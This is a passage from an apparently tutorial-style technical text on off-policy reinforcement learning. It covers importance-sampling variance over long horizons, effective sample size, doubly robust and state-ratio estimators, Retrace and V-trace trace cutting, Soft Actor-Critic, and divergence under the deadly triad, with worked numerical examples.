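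Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2020), in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, prove that this pattern is general. Under standard conditions on how the environment mixes, the weight of a trajectory tends to zero with probability 1 as the trajectory lengthens, even though the average weight is always 1. In the 0.6/0.4 example, a typical weight is about 0.13 after 100 steps and about a billionth after 1,000. They also prove that the variance of ordinary importance sampling grows at least exponentially with the number of steps. The rate depends on how much the policies differ, so collecting data with a policy close to the target allows a longer horizon, but still a limited one.

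### Effective sample size and its blind spot

A log of 1,000 trajectories that is worth 20 should carry a warning. The usual one is the *effective sample size*,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of trajectory $i$. The formula comes from treating the weights as fixed and giving every return the same variance $\sigma^2$. The variance of the weighted average is then $\sigma^2\sum_i w_i^2/(\sum_i w_i)^2$, which equals the variance of a plain average over $n_{\text{eff}}$ returns. If all the weights are equal, the effective sample size is $n$. If one weight dwarfs the rest, it is close to 1. For the three evenings in the table it is exactly 2.

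The formula for effective sample size uses only the weights in the log, so its result can be high even when the log is missing actions the target policy would often take. If the delivery robot's cautious policy crosses the road 1% of the time, a log of 100 decisions has a 37% chance of containing no crossing. In that case, every weight is about 0.505 and the effective sample size is 100, the maximum, although the target policy would cross half the time.

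The same thing happens in the 0.6/0.4 example, but it is harder to notice. The trajectories that contribute most to the mean squared weight take the favoured action about 69 times in 100. Under a fair coin, only about one trajectory in ten thousand takes it at least that often, so a log of 1,000 will probably contain none. The mean squared weight measured from the log therefore usually comes out well below 50 and the effective sample size well above 20, which makes the diagnostic too optimistic in the situation it is meant to detect.

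*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* simulates a programme in which a counsellor decides each period whether to make an extra visit to a family. Five states describe how well the family is doing. Because the whole problem is known, the variance of the importance weights can be calculated exactly. Each step multiplies the mean squared weight by a factor between 1.06 and 1.64, depending on the state. The variance grows from 2.8 at 4 steps to 256 at 16, about 73,000 at 32 and about 5.8 billion at 64.

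The same variance, measured from 100,000 simulated episodes, was lower at 64 steps than at 32, so an analyst with only the log would have concluded that the longer task was easier. The true variance can't fall as steps are added, because each new ratio averages 1 whatever has happened before, and multiplying by it can only spread the weights further. The measured variance fell because almost all of the variance at 64 steps comes from trajectories too rare to appear among 100,000 episodes.

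A low effective sample size is good evidence that an estimate is bad, but a high one is only weak evidence that it is good. The average weight is a useful second check, and it reveals the missing crossings in the robot's log. But even with an average of 0.99, the log may be missing 1% of the target policy's behaviour, and the accidents may occur in that 1%.

### Fewer ratios, but not always less noise

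Per-decision weighting shortens the products of importance weights, but Liu, Bacon and Brunskill show that this need not reduce the variance. They calculated exact variances for three two-step problems in which the behaviour policy chose actions by coin toss. In one problem, the variance was 0.12 for ordinary importance sampling and 0.24 for the per-decision version. In another, ordinary importance sampling had the higher variance, at 0.54 compared with 0.45.

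Per-decision weighting can increase variance when rewards at different steps cancel. Suppose a robot pays a deposit of 1 at the first step and gets it back at the second, whatever it does. Every return is zero, so the ordinary estimate is exactly zero on every log. Per-decision weighting multiplies the payment by $\rho_1$ and the refund by $\rho_1\rho_2$. These weights usually differ, so the two terms no longer cancel and the estimate becomes noisy, even though shortening the products reduced the variance of the individual terms.

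Per-decision weighting is guaranteed to help when the weight of a trajectory so far is positively correlated with its weighted rewards. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill expect this when the target policy is near-optimal, because such a policy favours trajectories with high rewards. Over long horizons, the per-decision variance still grows exponentially if rewards continue and the discount factor is close to 1. Their simplest condition for avoiding exponential growth is that the largest possible ratio times $\gamma$ is at most 1. With $\gamma=0.99$, no ratio could exceed about 1.01, so even the mild 0.6/0.4 example fails this condition by a wide margin.

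The effect also appears in tests larger than these tiny counterexamples. *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (Bossens and Thomas) reports simulations of tasks in which a lift carries the agent from one side to the other, whatever the agent does inside. In the largest deterministic version, with 1,000 episodes per run, the mean squared error was 0.30 for ordinary importance sampling and 15.2 for the per-decision version.

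Their own remedy drops ratios by state instead of by time. They fit a model of the environment, estimate the Q-function of the target policy, and call a state negligible if all its actions have nearly the same value at every step. They set the ratios from negligible states to 1. A state inside the lift is negligible, for example, because nothing the agent does there matters. The method lowered the error of ordinary importance sampling from 0.30 to 0.003. Its variance bound grows with the number of visits to states where the choice of action matters, which may be far smaller than the length of the trajectory. The method adds some bias if the model wrongly marks a state as negligible, and it helps little in tasks where most choices matter.

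### Doubly robust estimation

The *direct method* uses no importance weights. It fits a Q-function for the target policy to the logged data and averages the function's predictions over the starting states. Its estimates have low variance, but if the fitted function is wrong, more data of the same kind may not correct it.

The risk of a wrong estimate is greatest where the log has no data. *An Empirical Analysis of Off-policy Learning in Discrete MDPs* (Păduraru, Precup and colleagues, 2012) tested estimators on a simulated duck population, with a behaviour policy that discouraged hunting and a target policy that encouraged it. The model-based estimator used a default reward for any state-action pair missing from the log. It beat the importance sampling methods with a default of 0 but did noticeably worse with a default of 10. The default of 0 worked well only by luck, because heavy hunting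 depletes the population and so the true rewards were close to zero.

*Doubly robust* estimation uses the fitted function for a first guess and the importance weights to correct it. For a single decision, with $\hat Q$ the fitted function and $\hat V(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\hat Q(s,a)$ its prediction for the target policy, each record contributes

$$\hat V(s)+\rho\,\bigl(r-\hat Q(s,a)\bigr).$$

The term in brackets is the model's error on the action actually taken. Only this error is weighted, so if the model is fairly accurate, the large weights multiply small numbers.

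In the music app example, the new policy reverses the old one's 80/20 split and is worth 1.8 minutes. Suppose the model is right about A but predicts 1.5 minutes for B instead of 2. The model alone then gives an estimate of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.4 minutes. Each logged play of B has an error of 0.5 and a weight of 4, so it adds 2 to the total, or 0.2 to the average over the ten records.

| Plays of B among ten records | Ordinary importance sampling | Doubly robust |
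|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 1.03 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 2.58 | 2.0 |

The doubly robust estimate is still right on average, and it moves about a quarter as much with the luck of the draw.

For longer trajectories, Nan Jiang and Lihong Li applied the same correction at every step in 2016. The calculation starts after the last step, with $D_{H+1}=0$, and works backwards:

$$D_t=\hat V(s_t)+\rho_t\,\bigl(r_t+\gamma D_{t+1}-\hat Q(s_t,a_t)\bigr).$$

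The estimate is the average of $D_1$ over the trajectories. Setting $\hat Q$ to zero everywhere reduces it to per-decision importance sampling. If the ratios are correct, the estimate is unbiased even when $\hat Q$ is inaccurate, as long as $\hat Q$ was fitted to different trajectories from the ones being evaluated. In practice, analysts split the log, fit $\hat Q$ on one part, evaluate the policy on the other, and then swap the parts.

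The name refers to a second guarantee, that the estimate is also right on average if the model is correct but the ratios are wrong, as they may be when the behaviour policy had to be estimated. The error in any one estimate can still be large. In the home-visiting simulation, with 500 trajectories of 16 steps, the root-mean-square error was 0.76 with both the model and the ratios right, 0.78 with only the model wrong, and 6.4 with only the ratios wrong. In the last case the bias was statistically indistinguishable from zero, but the typical error was about eight times as large as in the other two.

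Long horizons remain a problem even with a perfect model. If $\hat Q$ is exact, the bracket still contains the randomness in each reward and next state, and the correction multiplies this noise by the product of all the ratios so far. In the same simulation, with 500 trajectories of 64 steps, the doubly robust estimate had a typical error 1.24 times the value it was estimating.

Philip Thomas and Emma Brunskill responded to this in 2016 with two estimators. The first, the weighted doubly robust estimator, divides by the total weight at each step, as weighted importance sampling does. It lowered the error in the 64-step test from 1.24 to 0.21 times the true value. The second, MAGIC, makes several estimates, each using weighted corrections for the first few steps and the model for the rest, and blends them to minimise an estimate of the mean squared error. Neither estimator is exactly unbiased,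 but unbiasedness was of very little use on a long task.

### Weighting states instead of histories

*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) avoids the product of ratios by comparing how often the two policies visit each state, regardless of the path taken. In its motivating example, the states form a circle. The behaviour policy mostly moves clockwise, and the target policy mostly moves anticlockwise, with the probabilities reversed. If these are 80% and 20%, each step multiplies the mean squared weight by 3.25, so it reaches about 17 billion after 20 steps. But by symmetry, both policies spend the same share of their time in every state. Estimating the average reward therefore requires only the ratio for the current action, and the mean squared weight stays at 3.25 however long the agent keeps going.

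In general, a record of action $a$ in state $s$ gets the weight

$$w(s)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{b(a\mid s)},\qquad w(s)=\frac{d_\pi(s)}{d_b(s)},$$

where $d_\pi(s)$ and $d_b(s)$ are the shares of time the target and behaviour policies spend in $s$. The difficulty is that nobody has run the target policy, so $d_\pi$ is unknown.

It can be inferred from a balance condition. In the long run, the weight that flows into a state must equal the weight of the state itself. For every state $s'$, averaging over the logged transitions that lead to $s'$,

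$$\mathbb{E}\left[w(s)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{b(a\mid s)}\;\middle|\;s'\right]=w(s').$$

We can check this on the music app by taking the last song played as the state. The old policy spends 80% of its time in the state "A has just played" and the new one spends 20%, so $w$ is 0.25 for that state and 4 for the other. Transitions into the first state come from A 80% of the time and from B 20%, so the average $w$ before the transition is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 4 = 1. The action in these transitions was A, which has a ratio of 0.25, and 1 × 0.25 equals the weight of the state. No record gets a weight above 4 × 4 = 16, however many songs are played.

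With many states, a log rarely contains two transitions into exactly the same one, so the average for each $s'$ cannot be computed separately. Liu, Tang and colleagues instead multiply the imbalance by a test function $f(s')$ and average over the whole log:

$$L(w,f)=\mathbb{E}_b\left[\left(w(s)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{b(a\mid s)}-w(s')\right)f(s')\right].$$

The right $w$ makes this zero for every $f$. The method looks for the $w$ with the smallest worst-case violation over a large class of test functions. It holds the average of $w$ at 1 to rule out $w = 0$ everywhere. If the class includes the target policy's true value function, the worst-case violation is also an upper limit on the error a wrong $w$ causes in the final estimate.

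They tested the method on a taxi simulation with 2,000 states, a pendulum and a traffic-light simulator. On the taxi task, its estimates were almost as accurate as those from running the target policy. They became more accurate as the trajectories lengthened, while the importance sampling methods became less accurate. However, the two policies in the taxi test were very similar. The target policy came from 1,000 rounds of Q-learning, and the behaviour policy mixed it with a version from round 950.

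Later results are more mixed. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill prove that if the ratios are bounded, the variance grows only with the square of the horizon, but they assume the true state ratios are available. In one of their two-step problems, the variance is higher with exact state ratios (0.32) than with ordinary importance sampling (0.23). In the deterministic lift task, Bossens and Thomas found mean squared errors between 533 and 803 for estimated state ratios, while the error for ordinary importance sampling never exceeded 0.31. This is probably because the method assumes the agent settles into a steady pattern of visits, which never happens on a short trip that includes a lift ride.

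For tasks with a fixed end, a version called marginalised importance sampling estimates a separate state ratio for each step. It starts from the initial states and carries the estimate forward one transition at a time. In the home-visiting simulation, the variance of these ratios was 6.3 at 64 steps, compared with 5.8 billion for the product of action ratios.

This saving depends on the recorded state containing everything relevant about the past. If listeners tire of B after hearing it three times, but the app records only the last song, then listeners in the same recorded state can respond to B differently. State ratios will then be wrong no matter how much data there is. The full product of ratios does not need this assumption, because it weights the whole history that led to each reward.

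### Which estimator suits which data

The home-visiting simulation, published in March 2026, compares seven estimators on the same logs. The second column below gives the root-mean-square error with 2,000 trajectories of 16 steps. The third gives the error as a multiple of the true value, with 500 trajectories of 64 steps.

| Estimator | Error at 16 steps | Relative error at 64 steps |
|---|---|---|
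| Direct method | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Marginalised importance sampling | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Weighted doubly robust | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Doubly robust | 0.37 | 1.24 |
| Weighted importance sampling, step by step | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Per-decision importance sampling | 0.60 | 2.06 |
| Ordinary importance sampling | 1.56 | 2.85 |

The direct method is easily the most accurate here, but the test favors it. There are five states and two actions, the log covers them all, and the model has the right form. When the researcher made the model wrong on purpose, the direct method's error with 500 trajectories of 16 steps rose from 0.21 to 0.41, nearly all of it bias. That was still lower than the doubly robust estimate's error of 0.78 with the same wrong model, but bias does not shrink with more data. If the doubly robust error falls with the square root of the sample size, as expected, the two errors will be equal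 at about 2,000 trajectories, and the doubly robust estimate will be better beyond that.

With one decision per record, the weights stay moderate and the balance between the methods shifts much sooner. The same survey includes a simulated one-decision problem with 1,000 records and known behaviour probabilities. With a correct model, the error was 0.056 for the direct method, 0.065 for doubly robust estimation and 0.099 for ordinary importance sampling. When the model left out an important interaction, the direct method's error rose to 0.093, while the doubly robust error rose only to 0.076. Doubly robust estimation is a sensible default for song choices, adverts and other one-off decisions where the log stores the probabilities, because it limits the error from a poor model and loses little accuracy with a good one.

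For tasks of a few steps, weighted importance sampling needs no model, and few methods are simpler. The weighted doubly robust version is worth the extra work if a reasonable value model is available. Ordinary and plain per-decision estimates are mainly useful when unbiasedness itself matters, for instance when somebody will average the results of many separate logs.

For tasks of dozens of steps or more, marginalised importance sampling or the direct method can work well if the state is complete and the log visits the relevant states often. State-visitation ratios suit processes that run indefinitely. If the log lacks many relevant actions, the direct method will still produce a precise-looking estimate, but, as in the duck example, that estimate may depend on the model's assumptions about the missing actions.

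If the task is long and the recorded state is also incomplete, changing the estimator will not help much. According to the survey, when the future may depend on the whole history, the best achievable variance generally grows exponentially with the horizon. The analyst can instead estimate something narrower, such as the value of changing only the next few decisions, or collect new data with a policy closer to the target.

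## Training from reused experience while new data keep arriving

The target policy is fixed in off-policy evaluation but changes with every update during training, so even the records the learner collected a minute ago come from a slightly different policy. The learner can correct for this with importance ratios or use an update that does not need them.

### The replay buffer

A replay buffer stores transitions, each made up of a state $s$, the action $a$ taken there, the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$. The learner runs its current policy for some steps, adds the new transitions to the buffer and updates on random batches drawn from the whole buffer. Murphy gives two reasons for doing this. The learner can use each transition many times, and a random batch mixes transitions from distant times, so the network doesn't train on a run of nearly identical ones.

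The behaviour policy of a buffer is a mixture of all the policy versions that added data to it. A learner that needs importance ratios must therefore store the probability each action had when it was chosen, as with any other log.

### Why a one-step update needs no ratio

To learn the Q-function of a target policy $\pi$, the learner can move $Q(s,a)$ a small step towards

$$r+\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\,Q(s',a').$$

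The difference between this target and the current $Q(s,a)$ is the *temporal-difference error*. The target contains the learner's own estimates for the next state, and updating one estimate towards another is called *bootstrapping*.

In the two-song evening on the music app, song A is again worth one minute and song B two, but now the old policy plays B 20% of the time and the new one 80%. If the first song is A, a one-step update takes the recorded reward of 1 and adds the expected value of the second song, 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.8, using the new policy's probabilities and the learned values. The total of 2.8 minutes is the correct value under the new policy. How often the old policy chose A first doesn't matter, because the update is only about what follows that choice, and the update doesn't use the second song that the old policy chose.

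A two-step return does use the second recorded action. After a first A, the logged rewards average 1 + 1.2 = 2.2 minutes, but the correct average for the new policy is 2.8. Weighting the second reward by the second action's ratio, 0.25 for A and 4 for B, corrects the difference. In general, a return needs a ratio for every recorded action after the first.

The uncorrected 2.2 is the value of playing A and then leaving the next choice to the old policy. *Off-policy Learning with Excursion Policies* (2026) builds on this interpretation, in which the agent follows the behaviour policy for a while and switches to the target policy where the return bootstraps. It proves that, in an idealised setting where the agent switches only once, repeated improvement against such values never makes the policy worse.

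### Weights that correct for the buffer

Many learners sample the buffer non-uniformly. *Prioritised replay* samples transitions with large temporal-difference errors more often, on the theory that the learner can learn more from them. In Murphy's notation, transition $i$ with error $\delta_i$ has priority $p_i=(|\delta_i|+\epsilon)^{\alpha}$, and the learner draws it with probability $P(i)=p_i/\sum_k p_k$. Setting $\alpha=0$ gives uniform sampling.

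This skews the data the learner trains on. Suppose an action has ten records, nine with a reward of 0 and one with a reward of 10, and the current estimate is the correct average, 1. The error is 1 for each record with reward 0 and 9 for the record with reward 10. If the learner samples in proportion to these errors, it draws the record with reward 10 half the time, and the average reward in its batches is 5.

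The usual remedy multiplies each update by

$$w_i=\left(\frac{1}{N\,P(i)}\right)^{\beta},$$

where $N$ is the number of transitions in the buffer. With $\beta=1$ this is an ordinary importance weight. The lucky record gets 0.2 and the others 1.8, and the weighted average is 1 again. Learners often start with a smaller $\beta$, which corrects only partly, and raise it to 1 during training.

These weights correct for prioritised sampling, so that the weighted batches fairly represent the buffer. Unlike the weights in the rest of off-policy learning, they don't correct for the difference between the policy being learned and the one that collected the data, because their formula doesn't include the policy's probabilities. A learner that uses multi-step returns with prioritised replay therefore needs both kinds of weight.

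### The importance-weighted policy gradient

Some methods adjust the policy directly instead of deriving it from a Q-function. They compute how the expected return would change with each policy parameter $\theta$, then move the parameters slightly in the direction that increases the return. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (Degris, White and Sutton, 2012) extended this approach to data from another policy. An *actor-critic* method combines an actor, which is the policy, with a critic, which estimates values.

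They maximise

$$J(\theta)=\sum_s d_b(s)\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,Q^{\pi}(s,a),$$

where $d_b(s)$ is the share of time that the behaviour policy spends in state $s$. Changing $\theta$ changes both the action probabilities and the Q-function, because the policy will also act differently later on:

$$\nabla J=\sum_s d_b(s)\sum_a\bigl[\nabla\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,Q^{\pi}(s,a)+\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\nabla Q^{\pi}(s,a)\bigr].$$

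The last term is hard to estimate from a stream of off-policy data, so Degris and colleagues drop it. They then multiply and divide the remaining term by $b(a\mid s)$ and by $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$, which gives an average over the log:

$$\nabla J\approx\mathbb{E}_b\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{b(a\mid s)}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,Q^{\pi}(s,a)\right].$$

In practice, the algorithm subtracts the critic's estimate for the state from $Q^\pi$, which reduces noise in the updates without changing their average. Training on each record then makes its action more likely if it did better than expected and less likely if it did worse, in proportion to the importance ratio.

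The ratio corrects for how often the log contains each action *within* a state, but not for how often it contains the state itself. Suppose the delivery robot has a single speed setting for streets and parks, and going fast gains 1 point per step on a street but loses 2 in a park. The old policy spent 90% of its time on streets, while the new one will spend 90% in parks. Averaged over the logged states, going fast gains 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 points per step, so the update raises the speed, even if the action ratios for speed are exact. Averaged over the states the new policy will visit, going fast loses 1.7 points per step.

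If the robot could set a separate speed for each place, the conflict would disappear. It would learn to go fast on streets and slowly in parks, regardless of how much of the logged data came from each. This is roughly why the theory holds for tabular policies, which have separate parameters for every state. Degris and colleagues first claimed a more general result, but they limited it to tabular policies in an erratum after Hamid Maei pointed out the problem. The approximate gradient is not the gradient of any objective, so when states share parameters, it is unclear whether the updates converge. *Convergent Actor-Critic Algorithms Under Off-Policy Training and Function Approximation* (2018) identifies the same problem and derives an actor update that follows the true gradient of $J$.

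Even the true gradient of $J$ may be the wrong one to follow. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Emphatic Weightings* (2021) points out that a deployed policy usually begins from the task's start states, not from the states the old policy visited. In *Generalized Off-Policy Actor-Critic*, Zhang, Boehmer and Whiteson (2019) say that the objective may be misleading about deployed performance and propose one that predicts it better. *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (2026) still presents the simple approximation as the standard off-policy gradient, along with its guarantee for the tabular case.

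### Retrace: capping the ratios in a multi-step return

The critic still has to supply the values, and one-step updates pass reward information back slowly. If the only reward comes at the end of a 20-step task, that information may take 20 rounds of updates to reach the first step. Multi-step returns pass it back faster, but they require multiplying importance ratios across steps, which produces the same high variance that makes evaluation over long tasks hard.

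Munos, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2016), in *Safe and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, put several remedies in one form. Starting from the current estimate $Q(s_0,a_0)$, the learner adds up the temporal-difference errors $\delta_t$ along the recorded trajectory:

$$Q(s_0,a_0)+\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,(c_1c_2\cdots c_t)\,\delta_t.$$

The methods differ only in the factors $c$, called *traces*, which determine how much a later error counts towards an earlier estimate. Importance sampling uses the full ratio. *Retrace* caps the ratio at 1 and optionally multiplies the result by a constant $\lambda$ between 0 and 1.

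Suppose the three actions after the first have probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2 under the old policy and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.6 under the new one, so their ratios are 2, 0.5 and 3. With $\lambda=1$, the running products are as follows.

| Method | Factor at each step | Running products | Converges for any two policies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | ratio | 2, 1, 3 | yes, with high variance |
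| Q(λ) | λ | 1, 1, 1 | no, only if they are close |
| Tree backup | λ × target probability | 0.6, 0.18, 0.11 | yes |
| Retrace | λ × ratio capped at 1 | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | yes |

Q(λ) does not correct its traces, and its guarantee holds only under narrow conditions. Suppose $\gamma=0.99$, the behaviour policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, and the target policy chooses them 60/40. The condition that Munos and colleagues quote then requires $\lambda$ below about 0.05, which removes almost all of the multi-step return. Tree backup is safe but shrinks its traces more than necessary. Even if both policies choose the two actions with equal probability, its trace falls to about 0.001 after ten steps, while Retrace keeps the full return.

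Munos and colleagues prove that Retrace's cap doesn't bias the final Q-function, at least with a table of values, even though truncating an importance weight normally introduces bias. The Q-function has the action as an input, so once it is right, the temporal-difference error after each recorded action averages zero. That average remains zero whatever factor multiplies the error, including a capped weight.

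The cap slows learning. In the 60/40 example, their bound implies that exact one-step updates need about 69 rounds to halve the largest error, tree backup about 35 and Retrace about 7. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Off-Policy TD-Learning via Generalized Bellman Operators* (2021) describes the same trade-off: the cap removes an exponentially large factor from the variance but makes each update achieve less.

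Retrace also wastes some experience. In the table, its product falls to 0.5 at the second step and stays there, although the third action is three times as likely under the new policy. *Improving the Efficiency of Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning by Accounting for Past Decisions* (2021) criticises Retrace because it cannot undo an earlier cut. The proof by Munos and colleagues allows any factor between zero and the full ratio, and the factor can depend on the history. For policy evaluation, a rule could therefore use a factor of 2 at the third step and bring the product back to 1. With a greedy target policy, Retrace loses its advantage over tree backup. *TBQ(σ)* (2019) notes that the two methods are then identical, and both cut the trace at the first action the greedy policy would not take.

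The guarantees, as *The Reactor* (2017) restates them, are for finite sets of states and actions. They do not cover neural networks.

### V-trace: a cap that changes the answer

Large training systems often separate acting from learning. In *IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018), many actors run copies of the policy and send their trajectories to a central learner. By the time a trajectory arrives, the learner may be several updates ahead. This lag is called *staleness*.

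Their critic estimates the value $V(s)$ of a state instead of a Q-function. The *V-trace* target for the first state of a recorded segment is

$$V(s_0)+\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,(c_0\cdots c_{t-1})\,\rho_t\,\bigl(r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)\bigr),$$

where $\rho_t$ and $c_t$ are both the importance ratio at step $t$, capped at $\bar\rho$ and $\bar c$. If the first three actions have ratios of 2, 0.5 and 3 and both caps are 1, the errors at those steps again have weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.5.

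The cap on $c$ affects only the speed of learning, as in Retrace, but the cap on $\rho$ can change the value the estimate converges to. This is because $V(s)$ doesn't take the action as an input. Even when $V(s)$ is correct, individual actions have nonzero errors, which cancel only if they are weighted correctly. In the one-song version of the music app, the new policy's value is 1.8 minutes, so a play of A gives an error of −0.8 and a play of B gives an error of +0.2. The old policy plays A 80% of the time with a ratio of 0.25 and B 20% of the time with a ratio of 4, so the weights are 0.2 and 0.8 and the errors cancel. Capping the ratio of 4 at 1 lowers B's weight to 0.2, the same as A's, so the estimate falls to 1.5 minutes, the value of playing the songs equally often.

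Espeholt and colleagues show that, with a table of values, V-trace always converges to the value of some policy between the old and the new:

$$\pi_{\bar\rho}(a\mid s)=\frac{\min\bigl(\bar\rho\,b(a\mid s),\,\pi(a\mid s)\bigr)}{\sum_{a'}\min\bigl(\bar\rho\,b(a'\mid s),\,\pi(a'\mid s)\bigr)}.$$

In the app, capping the ratios at 2 gives an estimate of 1.67 minutes, while capping them at 4 gives the correct 1.8. More data do not remove the bias from capping, but it is small if the actors are only a few updates behind the learner, since the ratios then rarely go far above 1.

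Espeholt and colleagues tested the V-trace correction on five tasks in a simulated 3D world, with and without a replay buffer that supplied half of each batch. On every task, adding replay improved V-trace and made the uncorrected learner worse. On a laser-tag task with replay, the average return was 34.5 with V-trace and 2.8 without correction. A simpler version, which used the ratio only in the actor's update, scored 26.4 on that task but beat V-trace on a water-maze task, by 54.7 to 47.1. Among caps of 1, 10 and 100, a cap of 1 worked best, so in this system the bias did less harm than the variance. The scores are averages over the best three of 24 hyperparameter settings, which inflates them for every method, but the gap between correcting and not correcting is too large for this selection to explain.

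### Soft Actor-Critic: replay without ratios

Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) avoided multi-step returns in *Soft Actor-Critic*, so they did not need importance ratios. Their method, SAC, suits continuous actions such as the torques in a robot's joints. The commonly used version comes from a follow-up, *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018).

SAC maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness:

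$$\sum_t\mathbb{E}\bigl[r_t+\alpha\,\mathcal H(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\bigr],\qquad \mathcal H(\pi(\cdot\mid s))=-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[\log\pi(a\mid s)].$$

$\mathcal H$ is the *entropy* of the policy, which is zero if the app always plays the same song and 0.69 if it chooses between two songs with equal probability. The *temperature* $\alpha$ sets how much the objective rewards randomness. If song A has a value $Q$ of 1 and song B has a value of 2, the best policy plays each song in proportion to $\exp(Q/\alpha)$. It plays B 73% of the time with $\alpha=1$ and 98% with $\alpha=0.25$. The entropy bonus keeps the policy exploring, and when two actions are equally good, the policy keeps using both.

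After adding some new transitions to the buffer, the learner draws a batch and takes four steps.

1. **It updates two critics.** For each transition, it samples a fresh next action $a'$ from the *current* policy in the recorded next state and computes the target
$$y=r+\gamma\Bigl(\min_{i=1,2}\bar Q_i(s',a')-\alpha\log\pi(a'\mid s')\Bigr).$$
Both critics then move their value for the recorded pair $(s,a)$ towards $y$.
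2. **It updates the actor.** For each recorded state, it samples a fresh action $a$ from the current policy and lowers
$$\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)-\min_{i=1,2}Q_i(s,a).$$
The actor computes its action from the state and some random noise, so the learner can follow the slope of the critic with respect to the action and shift the policy in the direction of higher value.
3. **It adjusts the temperature.** If the policy's average entropy is below a chosen level, $\alpha$ goes up, and if it is above that level, $\alpha$ goes down.
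4. **It updates the target critics.** $\bar Q_1$ and $\bar Q_2$ are slow-moving averages of the two critics, and they each move a little towards the current versions.

For example, if the reward is 1, the discount factor is 0.99, the temperature is 0.2, the target critics value the sampled next action at 10 and 12, and that action has a probability of 0.5, then the target is 1 + 0.99 × (10 + 0.2 × 0.69) = 11.04.

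Using the smaller of the two estimates helps keep the actor from picking actions that a critic has overrated by chance. If ten actions are all worth 0 and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages about 1.5. Two critics with separate errors are less likely to both overrate the same action. Haarnoja and colleagues found that SAC could learn hard tasks with one critic but learned considerably faster with two.

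This training uses no importance ratios because the critic's update takes the recorded action only as an input, and the current policy supplies a fresh sample wherever an action must represent its own choice. The buffer can therefore hold data from any source, including people whose action probabilities are unknown. The critic may still overrate actions missing from the buffer, an error that new data can expose but a fixed dataset cannot.

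SAC does not correct the *state* mismatch. Its batches contain states in proportion to how often old versions of the policy visited them, so the critics and the actor train most on states that the current policy may no longer visit, as in the street-and-park problem. Haarnoja and colleagues prove that, with exact tables and a finite number of actions, alternating full evaluation with full improvement reaches the best policy in the chosen class. The proof does not cover neural networks, which share parameters across states.

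SAC worked well enough to train real robots. A small four-legged robot learned to walk in about two hours, or 160,000 time steps, and could then handle slopes and steps it had not trained on. A three-fingered hand learned to turn a valve in 20 hours from camera images. With position readings instead, it took three hours, compared with 7.4 hours in earlier work with Proximal Policy Optimization. In simulation, SAC clearly outperformed the competing methods of 2018 on the hardest tasks, but these results provide little evidence about how it compares with newer methods.

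SAC is still taught as a standard method. The December 2025 version of Murphy's overview has a section on it, and Ghoshana Bista's 2026 textbook, also called *Reinforcement Learning*, treats it as one of the main families of deep reinforcement learning. SAC is therefore a sensible baseline for a robotics problem, though not necessarily the best method available. Murphy also describes REDQ, a later extension of the two-critic idea. It trains a larger group of critics, takes the minimum over a random few, and makes many updates per environment step.

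### When the value estimates diverge

Errors that come from the wrong mix of states can make the estimates grow without limit, as well as lower the quality of a policy. Murphy lists three ingredients for this growth, together called the *deadly triad*: off-policy data, bootstrapping, and function approximation, where states share parameters.

An example with two states is enough to show this. From either state, the agent can go to state 1 or state 2, and every reward is zero. The learner has one parameter $w$ and estimates the value of state 1 as $w$ and of state 2 as $2w$. The true values are both zero, so $w=0$ is exactly right. The target policy always goes to state 2, while the behaviour policy goes to each state with probability 1/2. The discount factor is $\gamma=0.99$.

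Suppose $w=1$. When the agent goes from state 1 to state 2, the target is 0.99 × 2 = 1.98 and the current estimate is 1, so the learner raises $w$ in proportion to the error of 0.98. This also raises the estimate for state 2, and therefore the next target. When the agent stays in state 2, the target is 1.98 and the estimate is 2, so the error is −0.02. Because the estimate for state 2 changes twice as fast as $w$, the learner lowers $w$ in proportion to 0.04.

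With correct importance ratios, 2 for going to state 2 and 0 for going to state 1, the average push on $w$ is half of $0.98w$ minus half of $0.04w$, or $+0.47w$, so $w$ keeps growing. The ratios correct for the choice of actions but not for how often each state appears in the log. Half the data still come from state 1, where the target policy would hardly ever be. For $w$ to shrink, state 1 would have to make up less than 4% of the data, as it easily would if the target policy had collected them.

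The classic version is Baird's counterexample, which has seven states, eight parameters and no rewards. The target policy always leads to the bottom state, while the behaviour policy leads to one of the six upper states six times out of seven. As in the two-state case, the parameters diverge even though setting them all to zero would give exactly the right values.

One fix is to multiply the ratios along the whole trajectory, which corrects the mix of states as well as actions but brings back the exponential variance. The other fixes change the update or the weights.

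*Gradient-TD* methods change the update so that it performs gradient descent on a fixed measure of error. Ordinary bootstrapping does not steadily reduce any such measure, because it moves the estimate towards the target and ignores that the target moves too. In the two-state example, the measure is proportional to the square of the average push, $(0.47w)^2$, which shrinks only as $w$ moves towards zero. The learner sees only one record at a time, so it keeps a second set of parameters to estimate the average push. Degris and colleagues used a critic of this kind. The methods are stable with linear value functions and need little computation, but they still fit best in the states that appear most often in the log.

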